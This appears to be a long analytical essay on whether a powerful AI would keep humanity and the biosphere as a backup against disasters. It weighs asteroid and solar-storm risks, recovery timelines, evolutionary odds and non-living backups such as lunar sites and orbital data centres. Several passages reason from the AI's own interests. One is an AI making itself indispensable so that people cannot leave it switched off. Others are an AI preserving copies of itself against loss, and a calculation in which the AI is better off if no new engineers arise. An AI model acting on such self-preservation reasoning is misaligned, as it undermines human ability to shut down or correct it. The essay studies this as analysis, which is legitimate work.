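The blast from a 1 km asteroid could devastate an area the size of a country, but dust might do more harm. If enough of it spread through the upper atmosphere, temperatures would drop and harvests could fail around the world for a year or more. The world's stored grain would last about four months at normal rates of consumption, so a billion or more people might starve. Computers far from the crater would be undamaged, but they would lose some solar power and might lose the people who maintain the other systems they depend on.

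A 10 km asteroid, like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, throws rock above the atmosphere when it hits. The rock falls back all over the world, heating the sky enough to start fires on several continents. Soot, dust and sulphur then block the Sun. Some climate models of the impact 66 million years ago suggest that photosynthesis stopped for up to two years, and the cold lasted longer. *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb, 2017) reports that about 75% of species died out. Among land animals heavier than 25 kg, only a few cold-blooded species survived. But around 90% of bony fish species survived, and life in the deep ocean was largely unaffected.

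How well machines fared would depend heavily on where they got their power. Solar panels would produce almost nothing in the dark, and dams might freeze. Nuclear reactors can run for 18 months or more between refuellings, and geothermal plants need no sunlight. An AI with reactors, buried cables and its own repair robots might keep working through the darkness, though the fires and earthquakes could wreck its mines and factories. Today's AI would stop once the people running its power stations had died or fled.

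In a long impact winter, the engineers would depend on the machines for food, because crops need light. Some people could live for a while on stored food or fish. Lamps could replace the Sun, but growing one person's food under them takes roughly 10 kilowatts of electricity, because plants turn so little of the light into food. A gigawatt power station, enough for one very large data centre, could power lamps to feed about 100,000 people at most.

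### Seeing one coming

The average interval between asteroid impacts overstates the present danger, because astronomers can check whether a particular object is on its way. Surveys have found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across, and none of these is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Fewer than half of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 m have been found. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which took its first images in 2025, and an infrared space telescope that NASA is building should find many more.

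Deflection has worked once in a test. In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 m wide that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. A small push is enough if it comes early. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second moves it about 3,000 km in ten years, and because the push also alters its orbit, the real shift can be about 9,000 km, which is more than the Earth's radius.

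The same spacecraft would hardly affect an asteroid 10 km across, which has several hundred thousand times the mass of Dimorphos. Engineers would probably need nuclear explosives and decades of warning. Astronomers may not find a comet from the outer solar system that early. They discovered Siding Spring in January 2013, less than two years before it passed close to Mars. An AI able to launch large spacecraft would have a strong reason to watch for such objects and deflect them, whether or not it kept life as a backup.

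### What it would take to kill everything

Sloan and colleagues asked how large a disaster would have to be to sterilise an Earth-like planet. Their test case was the tardigrade, a water-dwelling animal usually less than a millimetre long. Tardigrades can survive a few minutes at −272 °C or 150 °C, decades of freezing, and radiation doses of more than 5,000 grays, about a thousand times what would kill a person. The deep ocean would shield them so well that the water above would boil before radiation reached a lethal level, so a disaster would have to boil the oceans to sterilise the planet.

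The energy required is the mass of the oceans multiplied by the heat capacity of water and the rise in temperature:

1.35 × 10²¹ kg × 4,184 J per kg per °C × 100 °C ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁶ J.

That is about 1,800 times the energy of a 10 km asteroid, and an actual impact would need even more because it would lose much of its heat to rock and air. Only 19 known asteroids and a few dwarf planets are massive enough to deliver that much energy, and all of them orbit far from the Earth. To do the same, a supernova would have to explode at about one-thirtieth of the distance to the nearest star, and a gamma-ray burst would have to be within about 45 light-years and pointed at us.

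Sloan and colleagues put the total risk below one in ten million per billion years, but they also give a limit of one in 100,000 for asteroids alone. These limits are inconsistent, so the looser one is safer to use. They also allow that partial evaporation might set off runaway warming, which would lower the energy needed about a hundredfold, to a level still about 18 times the energy of a 10 km asteroid.

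Life as a whole is evidently very hard to destroy, but hardy organisms such as tardigrades can't replace electrical transformers, and the same paper describes human life as "somewhat fragile". The repair and rebuilding versions of the argument need enough people to run an industry, and those people must still have food and tools.

### The hazards side by side

The entries for grids, chips and robots describe physical damage. They don't include machines that stop later because nobody is left to maintain them.

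| Hazard | Average interval | Grids | Chips | Robots | People | Complex life | Microbes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geomagnetic storm like that of 1859 | 100 to 200 years, perhaps longer | Regional blackouts, some possibly lasting weeks or more | Intact on the ground | Intact | Hardship in long blackouts | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| 100 m asteroid | 10,000 years | Local losses | Local losses | Local losses | Up to millions of deaths near a city | Local losses | Unaffected |
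| 1 km asteroid | 500,000 years | Regional losses, less solar power | Regional losses | Regional losses | Possibly a billion or more deaths from famine | Some extinctions possible | Survive |
| Supernova within 300 light-years | 1 million years | Intact | More memory errors for centuries | More memory errors for centuries | Higher radiation dose | Little change | Little change |
| 10 km asteroid | 100 million years | Heavy losses worldwide | Survive in protected sites | Survive in protected sites | Most die, some groups might survive | Most species die out | Survive |
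| Gamma-ray burst of 100 kJ per square metre | 300 million to 1 billion years, perhaps longer | Probably intact | Intact on the ground, many lost in orbit | Intact on the ground | Most survive the radiation, food runs short | Many extinctions possible | Heavy losses among surface plankton |
| Impact that boils the oceans | Chance below 1 in 100,000 per billion years | Destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed | All die | All die | Nearly all die |

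Only the geomagnetic storm clearly harms machines more than people, mostly by damaging power grids. It fits the repair version of the backup argument as long as people are the ones who replace transformers. The 1 km asteroid and the gamma-ray burst harm people more than machines, because they threaten the food supply but spare most computers on the ground. After either one, a self-sufficient AI could more easily rescue people than they could rescue it.

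No row fits the rebuilding version well, because that version requires a disaster that destroys every machine but leaves a civilisation able to make new ones. The 10 km asteroid comes closest to destroying every machine, but it also destroys farming.

The 10 km asteroid does fit the evolution version if the AI relies on sunlight or human workers. People might die out, the last computers would stop, and small animals, fish and microbes would survive. An AI with its own reactors, robots and protected factories might not need sunlight or human workers. For the evolution version to apply to such an AI, an impact would have to destroy those sites too without killing the animals from which another intelligent species might evolve, and nobody knows how wide that range of impacts is.

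## Ask whether the survivors would bring the AI back

After a disaster that stops every machine but leaves some living things alive, the AI will return only if four more conditions are met. Enough of the right survivors must last until an AI is running again (survival). They must be able to repair or rebuild one (ability), and they must choose to do it (willingness). The AI they switch on must also pursue the same goals as the one that was lost (faithfulness).

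The chance of all four is a product, in which each factor assumes that the earlier conditions have held:

P(return) = P(survival) × P(ability) × P(willingness) × P(faithfulness).

If the four conditions have chances of 90%, 50%, 50% and 10%, the AI has a 2.25% chance of returning. Making survival certain would raise that only to 2.5%, while doubling the chance of faithfulness would raise it to 4.5%. *Goal retention AGI or ASI* is mostly about survival, the condition with the least room for improvement. Even if each condition had a 90% chance, the AI's chance of returning would be only 66%.

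### Whether people could rebuild

The repair version requires little beyond what engineers already do, such as replacing transformers and restarting grids. It is much harder to say what people could do if industry stopped everywhere.

*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, covers solar storms, nuclear pulses, cyberattacks and pandemics that could cause such a stoppage. It compares how much good money would do if spent on preparing for these disasters or on making AGI safe. The researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. They ran two versions with different inputs. Both gave about 99% confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on preparation, mainly because almost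 nobody had spent anything on it.

In the two versions, the chance of a near-total loss of industry is 0.3% and 0.09% a year, or about 26% and 9% over a century. Few people faced long outages in the extreme solar storm that Rivers and colleagues modelled, so solar storms probably can't account for much of that risk, and most of it would have to be caused by people.

The estimates of what happens afterwards are more useful here. Denkenberger asked the audience at a 2018 conference how much of humanity's long-term potential a global loss of industry would destroy, and the average answer was 16%. Sandberg's estimate, used in the other version, averaged 7%. If never recovering would destroy all of that potential, these figures imply at least an 84% or 93% chance of recovery. Both figures are opinions, and running them through a simulation 32,000 times adds no evidence for them.

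Food is the immediate problem, because modern farming depends on industry. Denkenberger and colleagues calculate that farming at pre-industrial yields, about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare, could still feed everyone if people planted the right crops and moved the harvest with sailing ships and animals. Ten shortwave transmitters and 4,000 receivers, costing about $5 million, would put 80% of the world's people within a day's journey of printed instructions. The whole plan would cost roughly $30 million, which an AI that seriously meant to rely on people would presumably pay.

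If survivors lost industry for longer than a lifetime, their descendants might have to start again from farming or even hunting. Luisa Rodriguez examined that case in a draft from 2019 and 2020. She assumed that an agricultural society takes 10,000 years on average to reach an industrial revolution, then estimated how much the remains of our civilisation would speed that up. Books would help a great deal, and about 80,000 of the world's 2.6 million libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Scrap metal would save survivors from smelting ore, and germ theory would keep more of them alive. Altogether, she expected recovery to go 3 to 90 times faster, taking 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 if the first industrial revolution was a lucky accident.

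Most of that speed comes from Rodriguez's guess that surviving institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, would make recovery 5 to 10 times faster. Rodriguez calls this guess "very speculative". Without it, recovery would take about 1,100 to 18,000 years instead of 100 to 3,700. People can also lose knowledge even when examples of it survive. Europeans walked past the Pantheon for centuries without knowing how to make Roman concrete, and islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to build seagoing canoes. Rodriguez expects modern libraries to make such losses less likely, but much of what chip engineers know isn't in any book.

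Rodriguez's final figure, a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery, is the chance that no natural disaster wipes people out before they finish rebuilding, using an extinction rate of one in 870,000 a year. The calculation assumes that people will succeed if they have enough time. She has since become more pessimistic, chiefly because extreme global warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

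Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, reached a similar timescale from historical data. Societies typically took about 2,000 years to go from hunting and gathering to settled farming, another 2,500 to become complex pre-industrial states, and another 500 to reach modern industry, about 5,000 in all. Jehn thinks people would probably get back to the pre-industrial stage but is much less sure they would industrialise again, because industrialisation has happened independently only once. China industrialised in about 50 years, but it could learn from countries that already had.

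Survivors would also find less fuel, because we have burned much, but not all, of the coal that was easiest to reach. Rodriguez points out that a single open-pit mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation and supervised her research, says in an essay excerpted by Gizmodo that a society might be able to industrialise without fossil fuels, but that it would be "extremely difficult". Charcoal could replace coal in many furnaces, as it does in Brazil. Solar panels are less promising. According to *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, which summarises Dartnell's work, old panels lose about 1% of their output each year, and making new ones requires much the same processes as making chips.

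An AI would also have to wait for chips, because a society with steam engines and electric light has industrialised but still can't run a large AI model. Britain began to industrialise in the 18th century, and nobody built an electronic computer until the 20th. Two extra centuries would add little to a recovery that takes 5,000 years, but in that time people could lose interest or fight, or their society could collapse again.

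### Whether they would want it back

*Goal retention AGI or ASI* says that survivors must be willing to rebuild the AI, but doesn't explain why they would be. Their attitude would depend on how the AI had treated them. People whose children it had cured might work hard to restore it, while those it had confined or bred as a repair crew might see the disaster as a liberation. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that humanity might deliberately shut down the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI, in which case the people who had cut the power would also be the ones best able to restore it.

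In the repair version, the AI would benefit from work that people did for themselves. They would mend the grid because they wanted lights, pumps and refrigerators, whatever they thought of the AI. But they could restore power to a city without restoring it to a data centre. They could leave the AI off for a year, see how they managed, and then decide whether to restart it. An AI that also ran the pumps and hospitals would be harder to leave off, which gives it a motive to make itself indispensable before a disaster. However, people who depended on it that heavily would be worse at repairing things.

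Rodriguez considers whether survivors of a disaster caused by technology would reject technology altogether, and thinks this unlikely to last, because every group would have to refuse it for centuries while any group that took it up again would gain better tools and weapons. The argument is a good one for steam engines, and it gives some reason to expect that somebody would eventually build AI of some sort. But it doesn't apply nearly as well to one particular AI, because a group that wanted the advantages of AI could build its own instead of reviving an old one with a bad reputation. A single hostile group might also destroy the old AI's last copy, making revival impossible even if people later changed their minds.

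Time would weaken both gratitude and resentment. Jehn writes that ruins might inspire later people to repeat our achievements or serve as a warning. After 5,000 years, the survivors' descendants would know the AI mainly through legends, if at all, and the AI could not influence which legends they told.

### How hard it is to evolve another engineer

If people die out, the evolution version needs another species to take their place. The main reason to doubt that one would appear is an argument the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Humans arose when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in total. These times are surprisingly close, since nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the lifetime of a star. Carter argued that if intelligence usually took much less time to evolve than a star allows, we should have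 appeared on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the rare planet that does tends to produce it late.

Carter explained the long wait by proposing that evolution has to pass through one or more "hard steps". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time". Popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and human intelligence.

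Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time τ and all n of its hard steps happen to occur. The chance that they were all complete by time t is then (t/τ)ⁿ, and the last one comes, on average, at

τ × n / (n + 1).

With one hard step, intelligence appears halfway through the habitable period on average, and with four it appears four-fifths of the way through. We can therefore estimate the number of hard steps by dividing the habitable time that has passed by the time that remains. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) uses 4.4 billion years for the time that has passed. That suggests four or five hard steps if one billion years remain, the traditional estimate, or two or three if 1.86 billion remain, the paper's highest estimate.

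The value of a backup depends more on which steps the survivors would have to repeat. If a disaster spared small animals, human intelligence would be the only candidate step left to repeat. If a technological species has the same small chance of evolving from such animals each year, and takes T years on average to do so, the chance that one appears within t years is 1 − e^(−t/T).

| Average wait, starting from animals | Chance within 1 billion years | Chance within 1.8 billion years |
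| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million years | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 billion years | 63% | 83% |
| 10 billion years | 10% | 16% |
| 100 billion years | 1% | 2% |

If only microbes survived and evolution had to repeat two steps, each with an average wait of 10 billion years, the chance of finishing both within a billion years would be about 0.5%.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that there may be no hard steps at all. Biologists tend to treat a trait that evolved only once as improbable, but the paper gives other explanations. The trait may have evolved several times, with the other lineages dying out without a trace. Or the first lineage to evolve it may have taken all the available space and food, so that no other could follow. Life may also have prevented itself from starting again, because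 oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the conditions in which it began.

They also explain why humans came so late. People seem to need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, judging from the highest permanent settlements, and an open fire needs about 88%. The air has reliably held that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the Earth's history. On this account, humans couldn't have evolved much earlier, even if the biological steps were easy.

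If Mills and colleagues are right, the evolution version is much more plausible. The oxygen is already in the air, so a new species wouldn't have to wait for it. And if other primates haven't become engineers because humans occupy that niche, human extinction would reopen it. But Mills and colleagues present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. A lack of oxygen can explain why no species built a furnace a billion years ago, but not why only one species that we know of has built one in 400 million years of breathable air.

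That single success is poor evidence about the odds, because nobody could ask about them on a planet where no technological species had evolved. We would see one such species in our past whether the average wait was 100 million years or 100 billion, so both the first and last rows of the table are compatible with what we know.

*Goal retention AGI or ASI* relies on the spread of intelligence among animals, but that doesn't settle the odds either. Mills and colleagues point out that crows use tools, wolves follow another animal's gaze, and octopuses solve problems although their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny worm. The ingredients of human intelligence are evidently widespread. *Homo sapiens* developed computers within only 200,000 to 300,000 years of its origin, but a species can have several of the same ingredients and never come close to building one. An octopus,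 for example, can't light a fire under water, so it has no obvious route to smelting metal.

### How much time the Earth has left

Even a slow process might succeed given enough time. The Sun grows brighter as it ages, which warms the Earth and, on most accounts, speeds up the chemical weathering of rock. Weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air, so land plants will eventually either starve or overheat. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, ran 29 simulations with a three-dimensional climate model to estimate when. If weathering responds strongly to heat, carbon dioxide falls below the usual limit for plants in 1.35 billion years, though some plants might last until 1.84 billion. If it hardly responds, most land plants die of heat after 1.68 billion years and the rest by 1.87 billion.

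*Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) examines whether weathering on the ocean floor could shorten the time life on Earth has left, and concludes that at least another billion years is still likely. Large random swings in volcanic activity could still kill plants sooner.

Engineers need both plants and oxygen. *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (2021) estimates that oxygen will stay above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 billion years, give or take 140 million. People and fires need far more than that 1%, so the period in which a new species could smelt metal may end somewhat earlier, although the paper's model predicts a sharp final fall in oxygen.

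It is therefore reasonable to allow about a billion years. Evolution took 66 million years, about a fifteenth of that time, to get from the small mammals that outlived the dinosaurs to people with computers. Getting there from the first animals took about 600 million years, more than half of it. Getting there from the first life took roughly four billion years, so a disaster that spared only microbes would probably leave too little time, unless Mills and colleagues are right that the environment caused the delays and evolution went faster the second time.

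### Whose goals the new AI would have

If the survivors managed to build a powerful AI from scratch, they would build it for their own purposes. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies to this AI as much as to the old one, so its goals could be almost anything. An AI whose goal was to calculate digits of pi would gain nothing from a successor whose goal was to win wars for a kingdom or to please a later intelligent species.

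The successor might even be a rival. Imagine that the old AI wanted to keep a certain mountain range untouched. With no AI in the world, the mountains would be fairly safe. A new AI might mine them. Say that keeping life gives the old AI a 10% chance of a faithful return, worth 100 points by its own values, and a 30% chance of a rival that costs it 50. The expected result is

0.1 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = −5,

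so this AI would do better by its own lights if no engineers ever appeared again. The numbers are invented, but they show that a low chance of faithfulness can do more than shrink the benefit of keeping life. It can turn the benefit into a loss.

For the AI to return with its old goals, something has to preserve them, and living things don't do that. A person's genes contain no record of the AI's goals, and a person's memories contain very little. The AI therefore needs a stored copy of itself that lasts until it can be restored. This is easy after a blackout of a few weeks, because the disks are still in the building. But Rodriguez and Jehn estimate that rebuilding from a collapse could take thousands of years, and that evolving a new species would probably take tens of millions. Whether any storage medium lasts that long is a separate problem.

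Whoever found a stored copy of the AI would also have to be able to read it. An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, which does nothing without a program that specifies how to combine them and a machine fast enough to run that program. Human survivors with libraries might manage this. A newly evolved species would know no human language and would have to work out that the object was a message, what the marks stood for, and what kind of computer to build. The AI could include lessons that began with counting, but it couldn't test whether the species would understand them, because the species wouldn't exist yet.

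The finders would also have to trust the copy. Anyone who could run it could probably study it too, and might well decide that an unknown mind from a vanished civilisation was too dangerous to switch on. They might retrain it first, keeping its skills and replacing its goals. The old AI would regard the result as another unrelated AI, even if it sounded the same.

If the copy has a 50% chance of lasting, a 50% chance of being readable and a 40% chance of running unaltered, the chance of faithfulness is 10%, the figure in the opening example. All three estimates seem too high for the evolution version. In the repair version, faithfulness could be close to certain after a solar storm if the disks are intact and the technicians were running the same system the month before.

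If every stored copy of the AI were destroyed, no number of survivors could bring it back. The stored copy is therefore the AI's backup, and living things are one possible means of restoring the AI from it. They are worth keeping for that purpose only if a copy exists and no machine sealed up with it could do the same job.

### An AI that would welcome any successor

A defender of the argument can reply that an AI might not care whose goals the next AI has. It might only want intelligence to exist. Almost any later AI would then be faithful to the first one's goal, and even an intelligent species that evolved 60 million years from now would satisfy that goal.

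The reply works for goals that any intelligent being would serve by existing, or by doing what intelligent beings generally do. An AI might want the universe to contain minds, or want somebody to go on discovering mathematics, and any intelligent species could meet those goals. The reply works in part for an AI that wants people to know more digits of pi, because a later civilisation would probably calculate some, though it would put less effort into the task than the AI would. It fails for an AI that wants to serve one company, obey one person or make as much of some product as possible. It also fails for an AI that wants its own existence to continue, unless it counts another mind with different aims as itself. Companies train AI systems to carry out particular tasks for particular users, so training seems more likely to produce narrower goals like these, but nobody knows what a far more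 advanced system would want.

The reply also gives the AI a reason to protect people that doesn't depend on their use as a backup. People are already intelligent, so an AI that wanted intelligence to exist would value them as part of what it wanted. It would have reason to protect them even if they never built another computer and no disaster threatened. An AI that specifically wanted *superintelligence*, and didn't mind whose, would still need people as builders. This is the only case in which the rebuilding and evolution versions work without a stored copy.

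## Compare life with backups that are not alive

An AI needs both a stored copy of itself and something that can restore it from that copy. An AI able to plan for an asteroid could buy spare parts, bury a second data centre or build one on the Moon. If these measures would protect it at least as well as people would, and at a lower cost, the sixth premise (that no cheaper backup would do as well) is false. This is the strongest objection to the backup argument.

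### Power supplies and spare parts

Geomagnetic storms are the most frequent of the hazards and the cheapest to guard against. A storm's current flows between the power line and the earth through a transformer's ground connection. A capacitor in that connection blocks the current, which is nearly steady, and so keeps the transformer's iron core from saturating. These blocking devices cost a few hundred thousand dollars each. At $500,000 each, installing one at all 10,464 US substations that Oughton and colleagues modelled would cost about $5 billion, roughly a tenth of the price of a gigawatt AI data centre. The devices work less well if only some power companies install them, because the current may then flow through unprotected transformers nearby.

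An AI could also stockpile transformers. A large one costs roughly $5 million to $10 million, and a solar storm can't harm a spare that isn't connected to a power line. In a 2012 test, a US government programme moved three specially designed spares by road from St Louis to Houston and installed them within a week. But many substations need their own type of transformer, the heaviest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and a human crew still has to install them.

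A data centre with its own power station doesn't need the grid, but it fails when its fuel runs out, after days with diesel or 18 months or more with a nuclear reactor. None of these measures would help a site near an asteroid's point of impact.

### Distance and depth

The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs left a crater about 180 km wide. A data centre at a random place on Earth would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of being inside a crater that size, and two on different continents could not both be inside it. The fires, earthquakes and darkness would reach much further, but a data centre deep in solid rock with its own reactor could survive them.

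Digging is expensive, and a working data centre underground can't be sealed off completely. Rock carries heat away slowly, so the data centre needs pipes or shafts to the surface, which debris could block. A switched-off copy produces no heat and can stay sealed. In 2020 the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of public code in a disused coal mine on the Arctic island of Svalbard, printed on film designed to last 1,000 years.

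### Storage that lasts

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Ordinary disks might keep it for a decade or so without power. Glass should keep it far longer. Microsoft's Project Silica uses laser pulses to write several terabytes into a glass plate the size of a coaster, and ageing tests suggest that the data would last at least 10,000 years. Researchers at the University of Southampton have developed a similar method for quartz and, extrapolating from heating tests, estimate that the data could last billions of years. No one can check that estimate directly, and burial on Earth exposes glass to water and moving rock.

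DNA holds far more data in the same space, but writing it is slow and expensive, and reading it takes a laboratory. Swiss chemists who sealed DNA in tiny glass beads estimated in 2015 that the data would last about 2,000 years in a central European climate and more than a million years in a freezer. Living cells would be a poor place for the copy, because two terabytes would take about 8 trillion letters of DNA, more than 2,500 times the length of the human genome, and cells tend to lose DNA that does nothing for them over many generations.

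Storage is therefore the easy part. A glass plate costs little and could last longer than any civilisation has so far, but it can't build the computer needed to run what is written on it.

### Machines that wait

Jared Reser, whose *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory* describes a brain-inspired design for AI, has proposed filling this gap with "Von Neumann's Ark", a self-contained AI that could rebuild civilisation after a collapse and revive people from their DNA. The name refers to John von Neumann, who described self-copying machines in lectures in 1948 and 1949.

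The ark would have to keep working until it was needed. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) points out that we have almost no evidence about how machines age beyond about 50 years. The best evidence comes from the Voyager spacecraft, which engineers have kept running by using spare systems and switching off instruments. Over much longer periods, metals become brittle, atoms slowly migrate through solder joints, and tin grows fine whiskers that can cause short circuits. In a vacuum, metal surfaces can weld together. The equipment meant to repair this damage would also age.

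These objections concern probes that travel between stars for tens of thousands of years. An ark on Earth could be much larger and could start up every ten years to test itself and replace worn parts. But its stock of parts would eventually run out, and it would then need the whole supply chain for chips. Centauri Dreams likewise notes that a probe that copies itself has to rebuild the industry that made it.

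The ark's knowledge would also go out of date. Reser warns that a present-day model with frozen weights may be very capable and still miss recent dangers, because its understanding of safety dates from its training. An AI restarted after 500 years might have outdated maps and climate data, and no information about who now lived above it.

A self-sufficient AI has a better option than leaving one machine dormant. It already makes its own replacement parts, so it can keep several small industrial sites running. No single machine then has to last long, just as a species can survive without any one animal living long. The AI still might not survive indefinitely. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues that self-copying space probes could face the same limits on long-term survival as living organisms, and that spreading through space might be almost as hard for them as for a biological species.

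### Data centres in orbit

Companies are already planning to put AI in space, mainly because sunlight there is nearly constant. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's plan for a million data-centre satellites. The company must launch the first by November 2033, half by November 2038 and all of them by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). The satellites would measure 70 to 75 m and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 satellites of its own. The start-up Starcloud raised $250 million in August to build AI data centres in orbit (Deutscher, 2026, *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*).

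The hardware in orbit so far is much more modest. *Space-CIM* (2026) mentions that the first H100 to operate in space, a chip widely used in data centres, trained a small language model there. On 1 October 2026, as part of Project Suncatcher, Google launched a satellite the size of a refrigerator carrying four of its AI chips, called TPUs. Beals (2026) announced the satellite's first AI response at the end of that month in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. The satellite has to radiate its heat because there is no air or water to carry it away. Google therefore runs the chips for 15 minutes at a time and then lets them cool, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*.

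Google had tested the same family of chips for radiation tolerance before the launch. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team put a chip and its host computer in a proton beam. They expected a shielded satellite to receive about 1.5 grays a year, or 7.5 over a five-year mission. The memory began to malfunction at 20 grays, but accumulated radiation caused no permanent chip failures at doses of up to 150. Particles also caused silent errors, in which the chip gives a wrong answer without warning, about once per 0.17 grays. At one answer a second, that is roughly one wrong answer in three million. This is probably acceptable for answering questions, but the team says the effect on training needs more study.

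The results are reassuring about ordinary operation but much less so about disasters. The gamma-ray burst considered earlier would give silicon about 280 grays, nearly twice the highest dose in the test and 14 times the dose at which the memory began to fail. Google's preferred orbit also passes near both poles, where the Earth's magnetic field gives the least protection from solar particles. A particle burst like the one in 774 might deliver several years' worth of radiation in a few days. A solar eruption could also cut power to data centres on the ground and thicken the air around low satellites in the same week, so computers in orbit and on the ground are not independent backups against solar eruptions.

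Satellites also depend on the Earth for replacements. Technicians can swap out failed chips on the ground, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call this impracticable in space. The simplest solution is to launch each satellite with spares. If SpaceX's million satellites lasted five years each, the company would have to launch 200,000 replacements a year. A constellation cut off from the Earth's factories would dwindle within a few years, about as fast as an AI's hardware on the ground would if its chip supply stopped.

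Launching a kilogram now costs SpaceX about $1,000, by one estimate that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. The Google team projects a price below $200 per kilogram by about 2035, if SpaceX keeps cutting its price by 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. The yearly cost of launching a kilowatt of solar power might then be as low as $810, compared with the $570 to $3,000 a year that US data centres pay for a kilowatt on the ground. If data centres in orbit become competitive, an AI would have copies of itself there anyway, and the backup would cost almost nothing extra.

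### The Moon and further away

A backup on the Moon would escape every disaster that starts on Earth and every asteroid that hits Earth. The Moon has no air to absorb gamma rays, but about two metres of lunar soil would cut the typical rays from a gamma-ray burst to around a billionth of their original intensity. Micrometeorites wear away exposed Moon rock by roughly a millimetre every million years, so a glass archive buried under a few metres of soil might last the tens of millions of years that a new intelligent species could take to evolve.

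People have begun sending archives into space. The Russian news site SecurityLab reports in *Резервная копия цивилизации* ("A backup copy of civilisation", 2026) that SpaceX launched a quartz disc holding Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels in 2018, and that the Arch Mission Foundation landed an archive of human knowledge on the Moon in 2024. In December 2026 Elon Musk proposed larger archives on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, but gave no date or method. He argued that preserved knowledge could shorten a decline like the one that followed the fall of Rome, which he said lasted about 500 years.

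*Surviving global risks through the preservation of humanity's data on the Moon* calls this "plan C", for use if humanity fails both to prevent a catastrophe (plan A) and to survive it in a refuge (plan B). Sending the archives would be cheap because spacecraft that are already planned could carry them as extra cargo. Commercial lander companies have charged about $1 million a kilogram, so a 100-gram glass plate would cost around $100,000 to deliver. But survivors on Earth could not fetch it until they had rebuilt a space programme.

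A working site that could send help would take vastly more resources to build, because it would need its own mines and chip factories. Nobody has built even a small part of one. An AI that built one would have a backup that didn't depend on the Earth or, eventually, the Sun. The Debrief's *self-replicating machines* recommends placing self-copying machines at many sites in the universe as the best route to long-term survival, partly because the brightening Sun will end life on the Earth's surface in about a billion years. Over that length of time, machines have an advantage over the biosphere because they can move.

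### When every copy fails together

Suppose an AI has three copies, each with a 1% chance of being lost over a century. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now add a 0.1% chance of an event that destroys every copy at once. With n copies, each with a chance p of separate loss, and a chance c of the shared event, the chance of total loss is

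c + (1 − c) × pⁿ.

For three copies, the chance of losing them all is 0.001001, or about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the first figure. Adding seven more copies would barely change it. Halving the chance of the shared event would roughly halve the total, so after the first few copies an AI should focus on finding and removing shared causes of loss.

Such causes are common. When a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, it disabled 12 of the 13 emergency generators because they or their electrical equipment stood where the water could reach. Distance would have helped there, but it made no difference in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world within hours. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand.

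The table compares the main backups against three natural hazards and a fault of the CrowdStrike kind.

| Backup | Severe geomagnetic storm | 10 km asteroid | Gamma-ray burst of 100 kJ per square metre | Fault shared by all the AI's machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centre on another continent | Probably survives | May survive if it has its own power | Survives | Fails |
| Buried glass archive | Survives | Survives outside the crater | Survives | Survives, but may contain the fault |
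| Data centres in orbit | Some losses | Debris may destroy many | Heavy losses | Fail |
| Self-sufficient site under the Moon's surface | Survives | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| People | Survive | Most die | Most survive at first, then food runs short | Survive |
| Biosphere | Survives | Survives with great losses | Survives with losses | Survives |

The lunar site survives all three natural hazards, so an AI that had one would gain little from keeping life as a backup against the kinds of disasters the backup argument usually cites. People and other living things do better than machines in the last column.

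### A backup with a different design

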